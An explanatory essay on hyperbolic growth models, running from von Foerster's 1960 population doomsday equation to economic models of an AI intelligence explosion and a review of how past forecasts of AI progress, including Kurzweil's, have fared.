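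People chose to have fewer children long before they reached any biological limit. Families tend to have fewer children once most children survive. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), a Czech report published as the date arrived, also lists family planning, women's education, contraception and the cost of raising children in cities as reasons. Advances in technology no longer led to a larger population, though a larger population may still have led to more technology. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline, as Südostschweiz (2026) reports.

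Some scientists objected from the start, calling the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that specialists already understood where population growth came from. Yet the specialists' forecasts were worse for decades. The economist Javier Birchenall wrote in an October 2026 essay for *Science* that conventional projections "repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s", according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). A forecast can therefore be more accurate than its rivals for a generation even if it explains the causes less well.

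Birchenall considers the mathematics sound but thinks it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the age of early farming, would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000. Von Foerster and his students, by contrast, calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These imaginary forecasters all use an equation chosen because it fitted the data up to 1958, so their shrinking errors are not good evidence that the forecast was converging on the truth.

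The hyperbola also describes the distant past badly. Extended backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,440 years. It gradually became faster than exponential, then accelerated further around 1700. The hyperbola covered periods in which growth followed different rules, so its good fit was weak evidence that growth would continue to follow it.

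Birchenall ended by offering his own doomsday date. If the world's population shrank at Japan's current natural rate of 0.77 per cent a year, he wrote, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. A constant decline at that rate would still leave about two million people on that date. He meant the prediction as a joke about people who now extrapolate falling birth rates as confidently as von Foerster extrapolated population growth.

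### Did the warning help to defeat itself?

A forecast can fail because people believe it and act to prevent what it describes. Von Foerster and his students hoped theirs would fail this way. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and MacEachern writes that the forecast began to fail because the world started to follow their advice.

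The paper reached a large audience. *Time* and *The New York Times* covered it, the comic strip *Pogo* ran a series about it, and textbooks cited the equation into the 1980s. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary. The equation appeared in a United States Supreme Court case on abortion in 1971, as a reason why the government had no compelling interest in a larger population.

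Some governments acted on the wider fear of overpopulation, which the biologist Paul Ehrlich spread further with *The Population Bomb* in 1968. India carried out forced sterilisations between 1975 and 1977, and China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. In Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, Roberto Natalini, who directs an Italian institute of applied mathematics, cites China's birth policies as an example of how such population models alert policymakers.

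But the timing is wrong for the paper to have been an important cause. World population growth peaked within a few years of its publication, well before those policies began. Birth rates then fell almost everywhere, and Spears thinks they would probably have fallen even without coercion. Ediev says people already had something like a peoplo-stat, since surveys in nearly every part of the world find that people want about two children.

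Von Foerster's own papers contain little sign that he changed the public's behaviour. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found very few letters from ordinary readers among them. One came from a woman in Nova Scotia who was pregnant again in middle age, against her wishes. She told him that overpopulation would soon cease to be a problem if women could have only the children they wanted. She already wanted a smaller family but lacked reliable contraception and a legal right to choose. Alarm about population may have hastened the fall in births in some countries, but none of this evidence connects the worldwide fall to the 1960 paper.

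### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Ediev thinks the hyperbola may reflect a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge, knowledge improves survival, and better survival lets the population grow further. The economist Michael Kremer built a formal model of this feedback in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

Kremer's starting point was that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. He therefore assumed that technology, A, improves at a rate proportional to population:

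(dA/dt)/A = gN

Here g measures how inventive each person is. Kremer then followed Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that population grows until it presses against the food supply. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × N^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is A × N^(α−1). If population always rises until output per person is down to subsistence level, N must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. The growth rate of population is then gN/(1 − α), and multiplying by N gives

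dN/dt = kN², with k = g/(1 − α)

This is von Foerster's equation, but Kremer's model gives an economic reason for the squared term. Kremer compared it with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population for most of that time. To account for the recent break from this pattern, he assumed in a fuller version of the model that population growth rises with income in poor societies but falls with it in rich ones, so technology can keep improving after population growth slows.

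Kremer also tested his model by comparing separate populations instead of relying on one long curve. Rising seas had cut these populations off from one another when the ice sheets melted at the end of the last ice age. The model implies that the larger ones should have advanced faster. By about 1500 the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania was further behind, and the small population of nearby Flinders Island had died out. This order fits the model, but there are only five cases, and the places also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

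His assumption about ideas is harder to defend for the last century. The number of researchers in rich countries has multiplied since the 1950s, but the growth rate of income per person has not risen for long. If ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, a growing population may produce only steady growth, or less.

### Hanson's steps and Roodman's odds

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three successive periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. He estimated a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, shorter than the world economy has sustained for any long period. On his account, growth jumped twice to a new constant rate, and fitting a single hyperbola to the whole record makes these jumps look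 like continuous acceleration toward infinity.

Each period grew roughly a hundred or more times faster than the last and multiplied output a few hundredfold before the next began. If that pattern repeated, a new period might begin within the century, with a doubling time of between 9 and 16 days. That range comes from dividing 6.3 years by the two earlier speed-ups, of about 246 and 144 times. Hanson described the evidence as weak. Two jumps are too few to establish a pattern, and the fit doesn't identify what would cause a third.

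David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, returned to hyperbolic growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), but gave a probability distribution instead of a single date. Von Foerster had given a margin of five and a half years, assuming that the hyperbola was the right equation and that departures from it were measurement errors. Roodman instead used a random process in which a larger economy tends to grow faster, but shocks also push it up or down, and each shock affects everything that follows. Farmer and Lafond had treated the cost of technology in a similar way. When Roodman fitted his model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, the median date for the explosion was 2047.

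Roodman did not expect infinite output and took the infinity to mean that his model left something out. In other versions he added natural resources that growth can use up, which allows the economy to collapse as well as explode. Recent history is a more immediate problem for the model, because an economy that follows his equation should usually grow faster as it gets larger. World output has multiplied several times since the 1960s, yet its growth slowed from about 5 per cent a year in that decade to about 3 per cent. His model includes randomness, so the slowdown could be a few decades of bad luck. But if falling birth rates caused it, the process itself changed. In that case 2047 is too early, because the date assumes a pattern of growth that had already ended, as the 2026 date did.

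### Could the feedback resume?

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the slowdown to a break in a cycle. For most of history, better technology supported more people, and more people produced more technology. Then rich societies stopped having more children as they grew richer, so wealth no longer increased the number of inventors as it once had. Artificial intelligence could restore the cycle, because a company that earned more could buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting twenty years for a child to grow up.

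If that happened, neither human birth rates nor the biological limit of about 5 per cent a year would restrain the growth of the research workforce. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that hyperbolic growth is again being proposed, this time for software, in models where AI systems improve AI systems. They also warn that the available measurements, such as how long companies run AI agents for each day of human work, do not show that this feedback is strong enough for growth to accelerate without limit.

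Besides a working loop, the argument requires a growth exponent above 1, which means each round of improvement has to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding the next idea. People must also stop being a bottleneck. If AI did nine-tenths of research but every project still needed human judgement for the remaining tenth, the supply of people would still limit the pace. Chips, electricity and the time that experiments take could also limit it.

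Birchenall extends his warning to AI, writing that current rates of progress may be real and have large consequences without inevitably leading to endlessly accelerating growth. If AI did revive the explosion, the old population curve could not be used to date it, because its constants came from human births and deaths. The date would depend on how quickly AI systems can improve their successors and how much harder each improvement is than the last.

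## How well could anyone foresee the date of an intelligence explosion?

Economists who model an intelligence explosion start with an equation that relates research effort to progress, then assume AI systems do the research. With one plausible set of numbers, AI software becomes about 500 times better within a year and a half of full automation. Small changes to the numbers can move the explosion by years or mean it never happens. The simplest version of the equation also leaves out the delays in real research.

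### A model of research done by AI

A feedback loop does not have to accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the example of the world economy, in which people use some of the goods they produce to build more machines, which produce more goods. Growth accelerates only if each doubling of the inputs takes less time than the one before, even though it adds twice as much.

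Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied this test to AI software. The group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their model uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = cA^(1−β)E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

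(dA/dt)/A = cE^λ / A^β

With a fixed workforce and β = 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on the software. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many. E is then proportional to A, and substituting E = kA and merging the constants gives

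dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the population equation, with a growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate falls.

The step from A to E is less certain when an improvement makes AI systems more capable rather than cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that such gains increase the number of effective researchers in the same proportion, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, and if so, gains in capability would matter more than the model implies.

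The automated workforce would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. In one test, models produced about half a million tokens while attempting research tasks for up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that AI with expert-level research ability would cost no more to run than current systems.

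### The forecast of seventeen months

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates of λ and β that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had made for three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.386. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double the efficiency of AI training. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. All nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

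If the calculation continues, all the remaining doublings take less than two more months, and A becomes infinite 19 months after the start. Chan and colleagues take this to mean that the model breaks down, as the population equation did.

The 17 months begin when AI can do all AI research, so any error in forecasting full automation carries over to the forecast date of the explosion. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate METR's faster trend and find that AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, though full automation would require more than that.

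The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Nine doublings | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 21% longer | 98 months | never |
| 1 | same length | 41 months | never |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 35 months | 131 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 25 months | 34 months |
| 1.386 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 19 months |
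| 2.094 | 54% shorter | 8 months | 8 months |

When r is just above 1, the date at which the curve reaches infinity is extremely sensitive to r. It is almost 11 years away at r = 1.05 and 54 years away at 1.01. The time for nine doublings, which make software about 500 times better, changes much less, from 41 months at r = 1 to 35 months at 1.05. A forecaster can therefore predict when software will improve that much with much more confidence than when, or whether, the curve will reach infinity.

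### How well researchers know r

Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent intervals for r are wide in all three subfields. One runs from 0.727 to 2.094 and another from 0.380 to 2.708, so both include values below 1, at which progress would slow after full automation. The third lies entirely above 1, with a lower end of 1.069 and an upper end of 3.212.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons these estimates could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. If ideas came from neighbouring fields whose workforce grew at a different rate, the count gives the wrong r. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from larger computers. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains only when developers have a lot of computing power.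 If larger computers did contribute to past progress, r would be lower than the historical estimates when the stock of computers is fixed.

The estimate of λ may be a sign of this problem. Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in the economic model the equation comes from, because researchers get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Teamwork might explain some of that speedup, but so might the extra computers that arrived with the extra researchers.

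Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools. Economists have also tested the equation mainly on fields that grew by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether it holds at the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that software is probably improving fast enough to outpace the growing effort that further improvements need. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, also belong to Chan's group, so it is only weak confirmation.

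### Acceleration without a singularity

The equation uses a power of A because a power is convenient, not because anyone has shown that progress follows one. Ord considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. When A is growing at rate f(A), a small increase dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

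t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, growth has a mathematical singularity at t*. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, going from 1 to 10 takes 0.9 units of time, going from 10 to 100 takes 0.09, and the next tenfold increase takes 0.009. The total never exceeds 1. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and every tenfold increase takes the same 2.3 units, so the total has no limit.

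Ord's most important example lies between these two. If f(A) = A log A, the time needed to reach a given A grows with log(log A), which has no upper limit. A rises to its square every 0.69 units of time, so it goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. It grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date.

This kind of growth could occur if the number of AI researchers were proportional to A and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 discussion because he thought a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the range of such functions is narrow. Replacing A log A with A to the power 1.001 brings the singularity back, and even a modest rise in the difficulty of finding ideas could stop the acceleration.

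A rising growth rate therefore does not show that a curve will become infinite. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite.

### How long one round of improvement takes

All these equations assume that each improvement instantly helps to produce the next. In practice, someone has to test an idea, build it into a system and often train that system before it can do better research. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. He compares this process to the howl that occurs when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them.

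When every round takes the same time, growth cannot reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then and each adds a finite amount. A rule that would produce hyperbolic growth in continuous time then produces only double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

A singularity requires rounds of improvement that get shorter and shorter. Ord takes his example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described an intelligence explosion in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the work behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. An infinite number of doublings would be complete after four years. The example leaves out the growing effort and money needed for each generation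 of chips, the physical limits on speed, and the time it takes to manufacture new chips.

Ord proves a general theorem about such loops. A becomes infinite on a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to an infinite total.

Greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the times shrink towards zero, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and adding only 1/n to A in the nth round is enough to produce a singularity.

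A shrinking doubling time doesn't satisfy the first condition, because doubling time also shrinks when each round takes just as long but brings a larger gain. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this improves only a small part of what makes it good at research. Developing better methods for a model's main training takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can last three months or more. Developers might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, but nobody knows how well that would work.

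If there is a minimum generation time, Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research and then settle into a much faster exponential. It would level off as it neared some limit on the technology. Li and colleagues reached a related result with continuous equations. In their model, A cannot become infinite if there is any fixed delay before an improvement adds to the research workforce. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which means A is squared in that time.

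The date when progress would become infinite, t*, is therefore a poor guide to when AI might become dangerous or useful. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of human-led progress into each year. A forecast of when AI will reach a particular ability would help a government more than an estimate of t*.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a machine's reliability rises to 100 per cent, its average time between failures becomes infinite. Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar. An AI system with an infinite horizon could do tasks of the kind in METR's collection without error, however long they were, but it might still be less creative than a person or slower to learn.

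### Improvements that arrive at random

The calculations so far assume that every improvement arrives on schedule. Li and colleagues kept the equation and central values from Chan's group but made improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement gets shorter as software gets better, but any single wait can be much longer or shorter than average. Li and colleagues then calculated the distribution of explosion dates, assuming the forecaster knows λ, β and the starting rate exactly.

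In the table, months are counted from the start of full automation, and an explosion means A becomes infinite. Li and colleagues stress that the figures illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

| Size of each improvement | Average date | 5 to 95% range | Chance of explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
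| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

When progress consists of many small improvements, short and long waits largely cancel out, and the date is predictable to within a few weeks. When it consists of a few large improvements, a single slow one can delay the whole explosion. The first doubling, for example, takes 4.5 months on average, almost a quarter of the expected total, and could easily take a year with bad luck.

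Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Reasoning models looked more like a large step than a 1 per cent gain, but they combined many smaller ideas. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in the data.

In this model, the forecast error shrinks in months as the intelligence explosion approaches, but stays the same in proportion to the time left. This is because each improvement speeds up the process without changing its odds. If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90 per cent range from 2.1 to 7.1 times.

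When the doubling time is 4.5 months, the explosion is between 9.7 and 31.9 months away. When it has fallen to one month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months, so the latest likely date is still more than three times as far off as the earliest.

This makes it hard to plan a response. Suppose a government needs a year to put safeguards in place and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the explosion. According to Li and colleagues, it would have to start while the doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The model begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a government that waited for full automation would have less than a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time.

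### Adding uncertainty about r

Li and colleagues next dropped the assumption that the forecaster knows r. They fitted a probability distribution to one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.727 to 2.094. This time they used the smooth equation, which has no random arrivals, so that only uncertainty about r affected the result.

There is a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1 and an explosion happens. If it does, the median wait is about 17 months. In that case, there is a 15 per cent chance that the wait is more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it is more than ten. Combining these figures gives a 63 per cent chance of an explosion within five years, an 11 per cent chance of a later one and a 26 per cent chance of none.

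The average wait is infinite, even among only the cases in which an explosion is certain to happen. In the smooth equation, the wait is inversely proportional to the gap λ − β, and the distribution gives some probability to gaps arbitrarily close to zero. Doubling a very long waiting time therefore only halves the chance of exceeding it, so extremely long waits, though rare, make the average infinite. A median or a range is more informative.

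The 74 per cent depends heavily on the choice of interval. Fitting the same type of distribution to the other two intervals gives about 51 and 97 per cent. The shape of the distribution also matters, and an ordinary bell curve raises the 51 per cent to about 78. Li and colleagues say that their calculation doesn't validate the distribution or the interval it uses.

### How early anyone could detect an explosion

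Even if nobody can calculate the date in advance, an observer might notice acceleration once it has begun. Li and colleagues tested this with an observer who has unrealistically good information. The observer sees every improvement and the exact time it arrives, and knows the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer must decide whether growth is accelerating or steadily exponential, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

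| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time before decision | Average time left | 5 to 95% range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

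When improvements are small, the observer has many waiting times to compare and can soon distinguish a trend from chance variation. With doublings, the observer needs nine improvements to do so. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and less than two months remain on average before the explosion.

Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues expect that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved this. No fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every acceleration, because a weak enough one looks the same as steady growth.

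People outside a company also can't count its improvements directly. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model in October 2026, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Anyone who wanted to count the manuscripts as new ideas would have had to wait for mathematicians to check them.

Even perfect data about the past would leave the outcome uncertain, because whether Ord's integral is finite depends on f at every higher level of A, including levels no system has reached. Growth could accelerate for a year and then slow, or slow temporarily and then accelerate without limit. Ord regards local measurements as useful but limited evidence, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues propose that companies also report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast efficiency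 is improving and what is holding progress back.

### Reasons the feedback may be too weak

In the model, the research workforce can grow without getting more computers for experiments. But AI researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. If experiments are essential, doubling the number of researchers may mostly make them wait longer for computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not remove this bottleneck, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results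 of large training runs from very small ones. If they could do this more often, experiments would not have to grow so much. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

Training data may also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt. AI research has a similar advantage, since a system can often test whether a change makes training faster, but in biology it might have to wait for a laboratory experiment. An explosion could therefore advance much faster in some fields than in others.

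Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the current strength of the feedback using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 per cent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

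This result is compatible with Chan's model, in which AI already does all the research. If people still do some of it, a 1 per cent improvement in software raises effective research labour by only φ per cent. E then grows as A^φ, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φλ−β). Progress accelerates only if φ × r is greater than 1, so with r = 1.386, φ must be more than about 0.72. The feedback could therefore be too weak to accelerate progress today but become strong enough before AI does all the research.

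The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic fits the view that the feedback is getting stronger, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without more computers, money or human effort. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is only rough, so neither result shows how close the threshold is.

### Several loops at once

Software could also help an explosion indirectly, by speeding up research elsewhere. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which advances in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better AI might help engineers design better chips, which could run more AI researchers. The model includes both this technological loop and an economic one, in which greater output pays for more research.

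World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* also describes the economic loop, which resembles Alexander's suggestion that companies could spend their earnings on running more AI researchers. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, though each loop might be too weak on its own.

In a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. Output became infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not change this result as long as automation advanced quickly enough. Much of the argument depends on that condition, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

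Feedback loops that pass through factories also take a long time to complete each cycle. They could make an explosion more likely but slower, and because each cycle takes some minimum time, real output would not grow to infinity as it does in the model.

A small, overlapping group produced the research behind these estimates. Davidson is an author of this study, Forethought's analysis and the paper by Chan and colleagues. Whitfill contributed to the estimates of r, the study of computing bottlenecks and the work by Cunningham and colleagues. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be. AI researchers more broadly are divided, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

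The date would also depend on what developers chose to do with the automated workforce. In Li and colleagues' smooth equation, A becomes infinite after 16.7 months if all the AI researchers work on making AI more capable. If half of them always worked on something else, such as safety, this would take about 44 months. In this model, diverting a fixed share of the workforce can only delay the explosion, but diverting a rising share can prevent it. With the central estimates, growth would remain exponential if developers diverted 47 per cent of the workforce by the time software was ten times better and 85 per cent by the time it was a thousand times better.

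## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

No intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody can test models of one against a real case. But many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, and they have erred in both directions. Predictions of when AI would reach human level or transform daily life tended to be too early. Since about 2022, forecasts of AI scores on particular tests have mostly been too low.

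### Predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 published predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, the earliest from 1950. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year.

They used the collection to test two old jokes about the field. One is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. This was false. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The other joke is that AI is always about twenty years away, and this had some support. Of the predictions they classed as expert and non-expert, 21 of 62 and 13 of 33 respectively put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They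 concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, so Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field.

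| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ after all, though the numbers in each are small. Predictions still cluster 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last. This doesn't show which group is most accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, which could explain the optimism in the first row.

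Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and also tended to place human-level AI about twenty years ahead. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed by 2012. Published predictions may also over-represent enthusiasts. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the collection apparently includes his whole survey as one prediction.

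A better reason to distrust these dates is that nobody could practise making such forecasts. Experts judge well when they repeat a task and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI makes one guess about a machine that has never existed, and may wait decades for the result. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting how long steady work will take but poor at predicting new ideas. Mathematicians, for example, seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasters who say AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed assume that no new idea is needed, often without giving an argument.

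### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's record is unusually easy to check because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) includes long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong had volunteers grade 172 of the predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people graded them for him directly, and a separate group did so through Youtopia, a volunteering website. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives their verdicts as percentages.

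| Predictions | Graded by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Kurzweil, on two different counts | 94% or 86% | – |
| For 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| For 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| For 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil clearly overrates his own record, but it is harder to say how good the record is. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, which was false, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was true but easy to predict. Counting these as two predictions gives him a score of 50 per cent on roads. Many of his other predictions depend on one another, so one wrong assumption can make several of them fail. Nobody recorded what other people would have predicted from the same list in 1999, so a score of 42 per cent could be impressive or poor. In *Futurist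 predictions*, Luu graded several futurists and gave Kurzweil only 7 per cent. According to Luu, Kurzweil relied on exponential progress, whereas the people who predicted well knew a particular subject in detail.

All the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 rejected his claims that phone calls would routinely include convincing three-dimensional images and that people would have artificial environments they could touch. He did better on privacy, predicting both strong encryption and databases that recorded almost everyone's movements. One reader of Armstrong's first assessment noted in 2020 that several software predictions, including live captions and machine translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. Graders who check on a fixed date mark a prediction that comes true three years late as false, just like one that never comes true.

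### Test scores that rose faster than expected

Forecasts of test scores avoid much of this ambiguity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) for a tournament with 172 questions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

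| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
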